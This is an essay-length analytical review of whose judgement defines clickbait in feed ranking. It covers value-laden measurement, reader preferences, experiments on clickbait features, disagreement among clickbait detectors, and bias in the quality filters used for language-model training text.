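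Researchers could use the community's own definition, but people within a community disagree, and any way of settling their disagreement involves a value judgement. They could study every definition, but there are too many. She thinks it would be a mistake to leave the choice to philosophers or elected officials, because value questions arise throughout the research and researchers learn things that improve their value judgements. For example, psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being partly because they know what happens to orphans in institutions.

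Nagel's defenders have a good answer to Alexandrova's second point. Researchers can limit themselves to studying definitions that people seriously propose. That choice involves values, but Alexandrova herself says that using values to decide what to study doesn't by itself make a claim mixed. Her third argument is also open to challenge. *Reformed division of labor for the science of wellbeing* proposes a revised way of dividing the work, whereas Alexandrova and others want researchers to develop the philosophy and the measurements together.

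Research on clickbait does support her point that value questions keep arising. The Webis group had to tell raters not to confuse irrelevance with clickbait, and Mordecki and colleagues had to decide how to treat a headline that would tease only basketball fans. A conditional claim that included every such decision would be very long, and whoever wrote it would have to notice each one.

### Alexandrova's procedure and its limits

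Alexandrova names two dangers of mixed claims. *Imposition* occurs when researchers build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. For example, some economists have proposed measuring a nation's well-being only by the balance of its people's positive and negative emotions. Citizens could fairly object that kindness, trust or justice matters too. *Inattention* occurs when researchers don't notice that they are making a value judgement. A British Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!", as if that settled how to judge a policy. A team working on clickbait would risk imposition if it treated lists as worthless when some readers value them, and inattention if it thought it was only describing headlines.

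She argues that science can keep mixed claims. They can be objective, in her view, if the values behind them have passed through a fair and open process, and she proposes three rules.

Researchers should first make their value judgements explicit. Sometimes one sentence in a paper is enough, such as "we assume that well-being consists in a favourable balance of emotions". They should also acknowledge that there are alternatives, and that the choice between them depends partly on values, not just on which measure is more convenient. This can be difficult when nobody has stated a definition. For example, some researchers measure children's well-being by combining figures on infant mortality, vaccination and school attendance, without saying what the figures are meant to indicate.

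The second rule is to check whether the disagreement about values affects the result. If a finding holds under every definition that people seriously defend, they needn't agree on one, but often it doesn't. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in 2010 that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth improves well-being may depend on which measure researchers choose. Similarly, a decision to demote "7 Warning Signs of a Stroke" depends on the definition of clickbait, because the headline meets Mordecki and colleagues' definition but not Ben Smith's.

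The third rule is to consult the people concerned when the result does depend on the definition. Alexandrova proposes that groups discuss the advantages and disadvantages of the options and try to agree. The groups should include scholars of the subject, the researchers who take the measurements, the policymakers who will use them, and a representative sample of the people the results will affect. For a clickbait filter, these might be media scholars, annotators and engineers, the company's managers, and readers. Publishers would also have a claim to be included, since the filter affects their income.

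Her main example is a British consultation. Between 2010 and 2012, the Office for National Statistics asked the public whether its proposed measures of national well-being were complete, whether each had the right scope, and whether the balance between objective and subjective measures was right. The final set included happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning alongside life expectancy and educational achievement.

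The example is weaker than the procedure she recommends. The consultation relied on a widely advertised online questionnaire, so respondents chose to take part and may not have been representative. The statisticians also settled much of the disagreement by including as many measures as they could. A clickbait filter can't do that, because it must either demote the stroke article or leave it where it is. If the company demoted everything that met any definition of clickbait, it would hide many useful articles, and if it demoted only what met every definition, it would demote very little.

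Alexandrova admits that her proposal would be expensive and difficult and might not work. The outcome could depend on how many experts are in the group, how its members reach a decision, and who has the most power. She thinks even people who disagree with the result would have some reason to trust it if the group had heard their views. That is plausible for a national statistic, where everyone has to use the same figure. It is less convincing for a news feed, because a reader who argued for listicles and lost would see fewer of them, even though the company could have applied a different definition to that reader's feed.

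## The view that readers should decide what counts as clickbait

A company could avoid that problem by not settling on a single definition. The fourth view is that a headline is clickbait for a reader who regrets clicking on it, whatever annotators and programmers think. "7 Warning Signs of a Stroke" might be clickbait for a neurologist, who learns nothing from it, but not for someone whose father has begun to slur his words.

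The case for letting readers decide is strong, because they know what they were looking for and whether the article helped, and a bad article wastes their time. Programmers' skill at measuring headlines doesn't make them good judges of what other people should read. Readers also disagree so much that any single rule will fail many of them, which is why Chakraborty and colleagues built a separate blocker for each reader.

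A company can let readers decide what counts as clickbait in two ways. It can try to work out what each reader would endorse on reflection and rank the feed accordingly, or it can offer controls that let readers set the rule themselves.

Either would change the usual practice, which *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) divides into three steps. First, designers notice a problem, such as misleading videos that people soon abandon, and give it a name like "clickbait". Next, they turn the name into labelled data and train a classifier on it, as Facebook did, though the labels can also come from users who flag items or answer surveys. Finally, engineers change the ranking. They may train the ranking model to avoid clickbait, favour product changes that make it rarer, or move individual items down as the feed loads.

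Stray, Vendrov and colleagues object that designers notice the problems that affect them and their friends, and that the process favours the designers' moral views. Yet they introduce clickbait as a "relatively simple and uncontroversial" concept, even though publishers argued about it in 2014. One of their proposals is to show people a summary of what they viewed over the past month, give them time to think about it, and then ask how well it matched their goals.

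### A reader with two selves

Economists use "revealed preferences" for what people's choices suggest they want and "stated preferences" for what they say they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a bowl of potato chips to explain why the two can differ. A party guest eats nearly all the chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

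In their model, a reader has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and sees one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the reader goes straight on to the next. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how the impulsive self will behave.

The model has four quantities. Each item is worth *v* to the reflective self while its interest lasts, and the time it takes could have been worth *W* elsewhere. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still wants more, and a probability *p* that the impulsive self carries on regardless. Then, on average:

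items read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the reader = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the reflective self wants. The second covers the items the reader goes through afterwards, which bring no benefit and each reduce the total value by *W*. If the total value would be negative, the reader stays away.

With v = 2 and W = 1, the same increase in reading can be good or bad:

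| Feed | q | p | Items read | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest for longer | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Hooks the impulsive self | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hooks it more strongly | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |

A company that counts items sees the number read rise from two to three in both the second and third rows, but the reader's gain rises by half in one and falls by half in the other. If *p* rises above its value in the last row, the reader quits. As *p* increases, the company therefore sees use climb steadily and then suddenly drop to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

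Reading can also increase without any appeal to impulse. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, a summary of the work, Raghavan (2022) gives the example of someone who needs one clear tutorial video but gets a series of confusing ones. Suppose that a page listing all seven signs of a stroke is worth 5 and leaves nothing more to want (q = 0). The reader views one page and gains 4. If a publisher spreads the signs over a slideshow, with each slide worth 1.5 and q = 3/4, the reader views four slides on average and gains only 2. A feed that maximised reading would show the slideshow.

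The company can learn more by asking readers whether they read things they didn't want to. The reader in the third row wanted two items and read three, so a survey would reveal the extra one, and the company could use that to calculate *p*. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regret about unwanted reading, because someone who never opens the app has no such regret.

People's behaviour over a longer period may also reveal more about their reflective preferences, since the reflective self decides whether to come back. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe a test in which Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. Removing the measures for clickbait and "ad farms" had the largest effect. After a month these users were more active on most metrics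 and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

This fits the two-selves model, but Facebook removed several measures at once, so clickbait may not have caused the later decline. People may also return to an app out of habit. Returning is still behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to two years of it as much as to one click.

### Choosing one signal to trust

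Companies record many signals, such as clicks, replies and time spent reading, and must decide how well each one indicates what a reader values. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) suggests choosing one signal whose meaning seems clear, called an anchor, and using it to interpret the others. The paper tests the idea on notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users. Its anchor is a button marked "See less often", on the assumption that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

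In a simplified example with invented numbers, readers value half of their notifications and press the button on 1% of all of them. They never press it on the half they value, so they press it on 2% of the rest. If they press it on 0.4% of the notifications they reply to, about a fifth of those notifications were unwanted (0.4 ÷ 2). There is therefore an 80% chance that a reader valued a notification they replied to.

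Suppose they press the button on 1.4% of the notifications they click on. The same calculation gives only a 30% chance that a clicked notification is valuable, which makes a click look like a bad sign. But people often open a notification to see what it is before rejecting it, so they may press the button more often on unwanted notifications they have clicked on. If they press it on 4% of those instead of 2%, the chance that a clicked notification is valuable is 65%.

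The real results were very similar. A click indicated a 32% chance of value in the version of the model that left out this habit, and 65% in the version that included it. Milli, Belli and Hardt judged the second version better partly because they expected every action except turning notifications off to be a good sign. That may be reasonable for notifications, but someone building a clickbait filter can't assume a click is a good sign, because the filter is meant to test whether it is.

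The method also requires three assumptions about the anchor:

1. It depends on value, whatever else the reader has done. For example, among people who clicked, those who valued the item and those who didn't must press the button at different rates.
2. None of the reader's other actions depends on it. This is plausible if pressing the button is usually the last thing a reader does.
3. It is equally strong evidence whatever the reader did first.

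The third is doubtful for headlines. A reader who rejects "7 Warning Signs of a Stroke" without opening it may only dislike numbered headlines, while a reader who rejects it after reading has judged the article. Milli, Belli and Hardt also needed to know how people treat things they don't value. They estimated this from notifications that Twitter had sent at random, and assumed that nobody valued any of them.

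"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" acknowledges that choosing an anchor means choosing what "value" will mean. It considers Twitter's "Favorite" button and notes that people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation politely. "See less often" has similar problems. A woman whose mother has just died of a stroke might press it on an article about strokes because she can't bear to see it, and the company would conclude that the article was worthless to her.

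### What readers say about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected, for each of 806 American users, the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said of each one whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

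Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, and its tweets as a whole expressed much more anger. So the audit supports the complaint that ranking by engagement serves people badly, but mainly for politics. It offers little support for the idea that people regret most of what such a feed shows them.

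In a newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X's feed with users' broader values. They asked 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to find those values in posts. Users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts.

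Replies may be part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies hardly matched at all, perhaps because they reply in order to argue. X reportedly weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and their records of individual engagement come from only 149 people, but a company should still be cautious about replies. The Twitter notifications study, however, found that a reply indicated a 93% chance of value. Both results can be right, because wanting to see a post is different from agreeing with its values. The company has to decide which of the two it means by "value".

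Choosing the wording of a survey question involves the same kind of decision. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Instagram and Facebook have asked people whether a post was worth their time, and Facebook has also asked whether they want to see more or fewer posts like it. A reader might say that an article on the seven signs of a stroke was well worth the time but not want another like it. The same reader might ask for more posts like a set of forty captioned photographs, even though it wasn't worth the time. The article would then rate higher on the first question and the photographs on the second. Facebook's 2014 survey about informative headlines might also have had different results if it had asked another question.

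A feed ranked by what readers say they want would rely mostly on predictions of their answers, because a company can't ask them about every post. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper were already using surveys about individual items. One of them said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation.

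### Asking people to build an ideal feed

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia asked about whole feeds instead of single posts in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (April 2026). Participants, who were Americans aged 18 to 24, first had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react naturally. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. They reacted to posts from unreliable sources about as often as to posts from reliable ones, but gave the reliable ones significantly more coins.

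Twenty people went on to an interview. Each chose one of three imaginary users (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and discussed what values should guide that person's feed. They then ranked or discarded each of 15 real Facebook posts. Afterwards, the researchers showed them the same posts in order of the engagement they had originally received.

The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than random selections did. They put more trustworthy sources near the top, and most participants found their own feeds more satisfying. Eleven mentioned accuracy as a value and five mentioned entertainment. Four participants, however, produced feeds close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a company, and the other two wanted a trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which sources were reliable.

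This shows that some people can turn their values into a ranking and explain the trade-offs, but not how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded the four people who had no gap. They also decided in advance which sources were high-quality, mainly using ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites.

Kim and colleagues also had participants choose for an imaginary user, so that they would worry less about how their choices would look. This meant the participants were deciding what someone else should read, as programmers do for real users. One participant left out dark subjects and said of the imaginary user, "I don't think they need to deal with something like this." By that reasoning, a kind and thoughtful person might remove the stroke article from a stranger's feed.

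### Letting each reader set the rule

If readers set the rule themselves, nobody has to predict what they would endorse. Large platforms offered more ways to do this in 2025 and 2026. TikTok has sliders for broad topics and lets people filter out keywords. In December 2025 Instagram began showing some users their presumed interests in Reels, its short-video feed, and letting them ask for more or less of each topic. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can request temporary changes to their feed in ordinary language by writing a post that begins "Dear Algo".

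On Bluesky, a smaller social network, anyone with the technical skill can build a feed with its own ranking rule, and other users can add that feed to their app. Users can also subscribe to independent labelling services and choose whether to hide labelled posts or just see a warning. One reader could therefore use a feed that excludes numbered lists, and another could use a feed of only numbered lists. Topic sliders are much less precise. They can reduce celebrity news but can't distinguish a teasing headline about strokes from a plain one.

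The main weakness of controls is that few people use them. Cunningham and colleagues report that usage rates are often low, although the choices of people who do use controls agree well with quality ratings and survey answers. A young adult interviewed by Kim and colleagues complained that platforms hide such options in their settings. If 5% of readers change a clickbait setting, the company's definition still applies to the other 95%.

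People may also misjudge what a control does. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) cites research showing that controls with no effect can make users more satisfied, and that users can fail to notice controls with large effects. High satisfaction with a "less clickbait" button would therefore not show that the button worked.

Someone must also decide what the controls are for. Kim and colleagues warn that sliders reflect their designers' idea of a good feed and could push people towards it. With a slider marked "less clickbait", the company would still decide what the word means. The researchers suggest letting people describe what they want to a language model instead. That would give readers more freedom, but a reader who typed "no clickbait" would be relying on how the model interpreted the word.

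A chronological feed seems to avoid these judgements because the company adds nothing to what the reader chooses to follow, but dropping the company's ranking can also remove its protection against poor sources. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The ordinary feeds had included quality measures that the chronological ones lacked.

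### Whether the reflective self should win

Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, and their results depend on this. In the third row of the table, the reader loses 1 from the extra item and gains nothing. If the reader enjoyed the item at the time, and that enjoyment counted for 1.5, the item would be a net gain, even though the reader's behaviour would be the same.

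The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise this kind of assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that many behavioural economists imagine a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, blame inconsistent choices on the shell, and try to "purify" people's preferences by removing its errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden see no reason in psychology to believe that a consistent set of preferences lies underneath.

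Their example is Joe, who takes cake at a cafeteria when the cake is displayed prominently and fruit when it isn't. Even with perfect information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control, Joe might still find cake more attractive when it was right in front of him, and he would not be making a mistake. Likewise, a reader may want political news at breakfast and captioned photographs at eleven at night. A company that surveys readers at breakfast will learn what they want at breakfast, and it needs some further reason to apply that answer to the evening.

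A defender of the two-selves model can point out that people often take sides in these conflicts themselves. Someone who sets a time limit on an app is asking for help resisting their own impulses, and a company that respects the limit isn't imposing its own view. This seems right when someone has asked for help, but it doesn't justify assuming that everyone who reads celebrity lists at night would want it.

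Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid assuming an inner rational self in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They count one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. If a reader always picks the stroke article over the photographs, at any time of day and in any position on the screen, the article counts as better for that reader. If the choice changes with the time of day, neither counts as better. Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to ignore choices that people made because they misunderstood their options.

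This theory gives a useful but limited answer about clickbait. Someone who clicks on "A Spoonful of Honey Prevents Strokes" and finds a small study of blood pressure didn't get what they thought they were choosing. The company can ignore that click and demote the article for the reader's sake. But someone who opens forty captioned photographs knows what they will get. If they sometimes pick the photographs and sometimes the news, their choices give the company no reason to demote either. The theory therefore doesn't settle many of the cases that people argue over, and an analyst must still judge which clicks were misunderstandings.

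Sugden himself proposes giving people more opportunities to get what they want and letting them take responsibility for their choices, which supports controls like Bluesky's. The hardest cases for this proposal involve serious harm. Stray, Halevy and colleagues ask whether a company that can tell that someone has an eating disorder should ignore that person's request for dieting videos. Many people who would be insulted if a company hid listicles from them would probably say it should, so the disagreement about paternalism is partly about how bad the reader's mistake could be.

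### When one reader's choice affects others

One person's clicks can also affect what other people see, because recommender systems learn from patterns across users. Publishers respond to demand too. If half of readers happily choose teasing headlines, publishers will write more of them, and the other half will have fewer plain ones to choose from.

Politics provides the best evidence of a conflict. Milli, Carroll and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted, out of the twenty or so they had shown that user. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Following readers' wishes could therefore leave them hearing less from people they disagree with.

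The young adults who built feeds for imaginary users didn't do this, and included about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking. But they were choosing for somebody else from a deliberately balanced set of posts, so the two results may not conflict. People might recommend more balanced news to others than they want for themselves.

One reply is that a company can deal with harm to others separately. When Milli, Carroll and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile ones, their simulated feed contained much less hostility towards the other side and no longer favoured the user's own side, without replacing any tweet with one the user wanted less. Tie-breaking only works where readers are indifferent, though, and the researchers still had to choose hostility as the harm to reduce.

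Another reply is to let everyone affected help set the rule. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues describe a volunteer food delivery service that built a model of each participant's views, including those of drivers, donors and recipients, and matched deliveries using votes generated by the models. The participants considered the result fairer. A news feed would have to represent far more people, many of whom don't use it.

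The objection is also weaker for clickbait than for political hostility. A dull list of photographs mostly wastes the time of the person who opens it, so it is reasonable to let that person decide whether it was worth it. But someone who enjoys the honey article may send it to a relative who never chose to have it in a feed, and the relative may then stop taking blood pressure tablets.

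## Do clickbait definitions agree, and whose judgement do they carry?

Readers can't judge every headline before it reaches their feeds, so even a company that respects their choices needs a working definition of clickbait. Careful definitions should pick out mostly the same headlines if visible features are what make a headline clickbait. But if the label depends on disapproval, or on guesses about what readers want, definitions may differ wherever the people who write them disagree about what is worth reading. The readers and publishers affected by a filter may also disagree with its makers about this.

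Clickbait is a construct, which means researchers cannot observe it directly and must measure it through indicators, such as a number or a question in the headline. If the usual indicators all measure one thing, headlines that have them should have the effects people attribute to clickbait, and detectors from different teams should flag the same headlines. Molina, Sundar and colleagues tested both expectations in *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* (2021).

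### Whether the usual features attract clicks

They chose seven features that industry and academic researchers often list: questions, lists, "wh" words such as "why", demonstrative adjectives such as "this", positive superlatives, negative superlatives, and modal verbs such as "should". (The paper's subtitle, "Three Clickbait Studies You Must Read", uses two of them.)

For Study 1, the researchers collected headlines from large news organisations and from sites that publish junk science, conspiracy theories or satire. A headline could represent a feature only if three automatic detectors all classified it as clickbait and it had none of the other six features. They edited some headlines to meet the second condition. They then recruited 149 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each person eight headlines, one for each feature and one with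 none. People could press "read more", "share", both or neither, and then rated each headline on scales from 1 to 7.

| Feature | "Read more" clicks | Curiosity | Credibility | Perceived deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 4.48 | 4.02 | 3.03 |
| List | 77 | 4.01 | 3.52 | 3.62 |
| "Wh" word | 74 | 3.92 | 3.60 | 3.32 |
| Demonstrative adjective | 71 | 4.12 | 3.74 | 3.16 |
| Positive superlative | 65 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 3.11 |
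| Negative superlative | 62 | 3.72 | 3.34 | 3.50 |
| Question | 59 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.15 |
| Modal verb | 55 | 3.51 | 3.25 | 3.05 |

Plain headlines drew the most clicks. The odds of a click were 2.22 times as high for a plain headline as for one with a modal verb, and plain headlines also drew significantly more clicks than questions and both kinds of superlative. Lists drew 77 clicks and plain headlines 84, which is not a significant difference. This counts against the idea that lists are much harder to resist, though a sample of 149 could easily miss a real gap of several percentage points in either direction.

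People also rated lists as significantly more deceptive and less credible than plain headlines. But the headlines differed in more than their format, so the ratings alone would be a weak reason for a company to demote lists. The lists included "The 10 ways Obama actively sought to destroy America", while the plain headlines included one about a cruise line's guilty plea over pollution. Many readers would presumably distrust the claim about Obama even without the number. Molina and colleagues recognised this problem and designed a second experiment to remove it.

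For Study 2, the researchers took a plain headline from Study 1, "Secret Deal Allows Iran to Expand Nuke Program", and had a former journalist write seven others for the same story, one for each feature. The list version was "Four Things to Know about Secret Nuke Deal with Iran". Each of 89 students and 160 Mechanical Turk workers rated one headline, assigned at random, then read and rated the same story. The headlines produced no significant differences in clicks, shares, curiosity, credibility, perceived deception or opinions of the story. So the distrust of lists in Study 1 may have come from the topics of those lists.

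But only about 31 people saw each headline, so the study could have missed modest effects. All eight headlines also contain the word "secret", which is itself a tease. A reviewer applying Facebook's test for exaggeration might have flagged even the "plain" one. Study 2 is therefore good evidence that adding a number to an already enticing headline makes no large difference, but weaker evidence about enticing headlines in general.

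The curiosity ratings pose a problem for definitions of clickbait based on its effect. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a study of training in clickbait detection, separates deceptive from non-deceptive clickbait but describes the main function of both as creating curiosity and suspense. By that standard, the plain headlines in Study 1 were the most effective clickbait, because they aroused the most curiosity. A defender of the seven features could reply that clickbait is a style, whether or not it works. But then a company that demotes headlines for that style can't justify doing so by saying that they lure people into clicking.

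### Four detectors and the same headlines

For Study 3, Molina and colleagues added a fourth detector to the three they had already used and ran all four on 371 real headlines. Two had learned from headlines that people had labelled, and two from headlines labelled according to who published them. Each pair was a neural network and a simpler program. The four detectors' reported accuracies ranged from 90% to 96%.

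All four detectors gave the same answer for only 175 headlines, or 47%. They agreed that 139 were clickbait and that 36 were not. If each had flagged headlines at random, at the same rate as it actually did, all four would have agreed on about 20%. But 47% is much lower than their accuracies of 93%, 93%, 90% and 96% suggest. Detectors that accurate make mistakes on 7%, 7%, 10% and 4% of headlines. Even if no two were ever wrong about the same headline, those mistakes would affect only 28% of headlines, and all four would agree on the other 72%.

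The detectors therefore can't all have been that accurate on these headlines when judged by a single standard. The 47% figure fits two explanations. The detectors may have learned different standards, since each one's accuracy describes how well it reproduces its own kind of label. Or they may have learned the same standard badly and failed on headlines unlike their training examples.

Agreement wouldn't guarantee a correct answer either. All four detectors classified "Greatest Military Coup Ever Could Now Be Underway on U.S. Soil" as non-clickbait, though Facebook's staff would very likely have called it exaggerated.

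The choice of detector also changed a factual conclusion. Molina and colleagues added up the shares, comments, reactions and pins that each headline had received, then used the same headlines and counts to compare clickbait with non-clickbait under each detector. With three of the four detectors, lists received significantly more engagement than non-clickbait headlines. With the fourth, a simpler program trained on people's labels, they did not. Anyone following Alexandrova's second rule, to check whether a result survives a change of definition, would not have reported a simple answer.

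Even where the detectors give the same result for lists, that result doesn't contradict the two experiments. Editors choose which headlines go at the top of a page, and a list placed there may get more attention because of its position. Molina and colleagues cite this as a reason to treat real-world engagement figures with caution.

### Labelling by source and labelling by people

Researchers can label headlines by source instead of having people judge each one. For example, a researcher might mark everything from BuzzFeed as clickbait and everything from the Wall Street Journal as not clickbait. The headline "7 Warning Signs of a Stroke" would then count as clickbait if BuzzFeed published it, but not if the Wall Street Journal did. A program trained on these labels receives only the words, so it learns how often similar headlines come from the sites marked as clickbait.

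The programs' disagreements are a rough test of how much the labelling matters. The kappas below, calculated from the percentages that Molina and colleagues published, measure agreement beyond what chance would produce.

| Detectors compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained on people's labels | 78% | 0.52 |
| Simpler program, people's labels; neural network, source labels | 75% | 0.47 |
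| Neural network, people's labels; simpler program, source labels | 74% | 0.33 |
| Both neural networks | 70% | 0.34 |
| Both trained on source labels | 64% | 0.21 |
| Both simpler programs | 64% | 0.21 |

The two detectors trained on people's labels agree best, which suggests that human labellers share some idea of clickbait. The two trained on source labels agree less often than every other pair except the two simpler programs, which agree about as often despite learning from different kinds of label. So "labelling by source" covers more than one definition, because each list of sites reflects the opinions of the person who drew it up. Peter Downs, who built one of the source-trained detectors, said of clickbait, "I know it when I see it", but his program learned from labels that didn't require anyone to look at individual headlines.

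The distinction is also less clear than it sounds. One of the detectors trained on "people's labels" used 32,000 headlines from Bhargavi Paranjape's online archive. Paranjape worked with Chakraborty on the collection from BuzzFeed and Wikinews. If that team also chose the archive's headlines by source, the sources' reputations shaped those labels too.

Labelling tweets as clickbait by their source can mislabel many of them, as a comparison of four news organisations suggests. *Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter X* (2025) looked for ten sensational features in tweets. According to a summary in UC Davis's magazine, at least one feature appeared in 51.8% of tweets from BuzzFeed and the Huffington Post and in 36.3% of tweets from the Los Angeles Times and USA Today. If a researcher collected equal numbers of tweets from the two groups and labelled the newer outlets' tweets clickbait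 and the older newspapers' tweets clean, the labels would match the ten-feature definition only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Reputations can also go out of date. In the Max Planck Society's *Journalism*, a summary of research on how online headlines have changed, one of the researchers warns that established media are coming to resemble problematic sources in style. Readers may already find fault with outlets that a list of sources would clear. When 55 Australian adults recorded content they considered false, misleading or untrustworthy, mainstream news was among the sources they named most often, according to AdNews' *Trust in news is being eroded by clickbait headlines* (2026).

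### How a study's definition shapes its finding

Recent studies that seem to disagree about whether clickbait works define both "clickbait" and "works" differently. In *Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter X*, tweets with more of the ten clickbait features received more favourites. The features include photographs, videos and hashtags as well as exaggeration and slang, and pictures were the most common. A tweet with a photograph above a soberly worded article about strokes would count as having a clickbait feature. People may simply like pictures, which Molina and colleagues' first experiment couldn't have shown because it used text-only headlines.

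Clickbait features are not all linked to higher engagement. ZME Science's *What makes a Facebook clickbait title?* reports an analysis by Anna-Katharina Jung and others of 4,000 Facebook posts from ten news outlets. Unusual punctuation in headlines went with up to 2.5 times as many reactions, shares and comments. Stock phrases like "this will blow your mind" went with fewer, and questions made no apparent difference. If a company combined these features into one clickbait score, it would hide their opposite associations with engagement.

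In *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar and colleagues (2026) had each of 203 adults rate true and false mock social media posts, both with and without a clickbait style. Participants said they were unlikely to like, comment on or share any of the posts, especially those in the clickbait style. They also rated clickbait posts as less truthful and credible, and the style lowered these ratings more for true posts than for false ones.

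Cooperativa's *Investigación concluyó que el "clickbait" ahuyenta las visitas y socava la confianza* (2026) describes clickbait as sensationalist or emotive headlines and images. This is close to Facebook's exaggeration criterion and has little to do with withholding information. The finding that clickbait drives away visits and undermines trust is therefore a reason for a hospital not to make "7 Warning Signs of a Stroke" more dramatic, but it doesn't show that the numbered headline itself would lose readers' trust.

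Cooperativa claimed in its headline that clickbait drives visits away, but the experiment did not measure clicks. Participants rated how likely they were to like, comment or share. A person may open a sensational post out of curiosity and still be embarrassed to share it.

Michael Craig, one of the researchers, explains the difference between true and false posts by the scepticism that false information already arouses, which leaves it little credibility to lose. That is plausible, though the rating scale could also be partly responsible, since a post with a low credibility score has less room to fall. Either way, the finding creates a problem for a company that uses readers' trust to identify clickbait. If style makes people doubt an accurate article, their doubt is a poor guide to whether the article would have been useful to them. A filter trained on such ratings could hide accurate articles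 because of their style.

The participants were also not typical of feed users. Cooperativa reports that they were aged 18 to 35 and lived in the United Kingdom, and that 70% had been to university. Vijaykumar and colleagues found that people who knew less about how news media work were more likely to find clickbait posts credible, and that the drop in engagement was concentrated among those who knew more. A company that treated the average reaction as "what readers think" would give more weight to the judgement of well-educated young adults.

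### What counted as "high-quality" text

Builders of language models face a similar choice when they collect training text from the web. Much of it is spam, repeated legal notices or computer code, so they filter it for "quality". For its 2020 language model, GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish approved sources from a random sample of web pages. This again labels text by its source, using books and Wikipedia instead of Wikinews.

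In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's published description. Their approved examples were books, Wikipedia and web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. The program learned which words and short phrases were more common in these sources than on the web at large, and gave each new document a probability of being high-quality. It classified 91.7% of test documents correctly, but this figure measures only how well it told the two collections apart.

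The researchers then ran it on 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They chose school newspapers because they could link each one to information about its area. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, on average and with other features held equal. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5. The preference for politics came from the choice of sources and didn't require anyone at OpenAI to think politics was a better subject than food.

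For 968 of the schools, Gururangan and colleagues also compared average scores with local conditions. Each of these differences raised the average by about one point when the others stayed the same:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more local adults with a college degree
- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students

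These effects are small, but they add up. The model predicts a gap of about 14 points between the newspapers of two hypothetical schools. One has 2,000 students and is in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home is worth $800,000. The other has 250 students and is in a fully rural county where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home is worth $100,000.

By itself, the link with wealth doesn't show that anyone's judgement of quality is wrong. Wealthier schools may have more teachers and equipment, and their students may write better as a result. The gap would then be a sign that the filter works. The whole model also explains only 14% of the variation between schools, and the schools were not a random sample.

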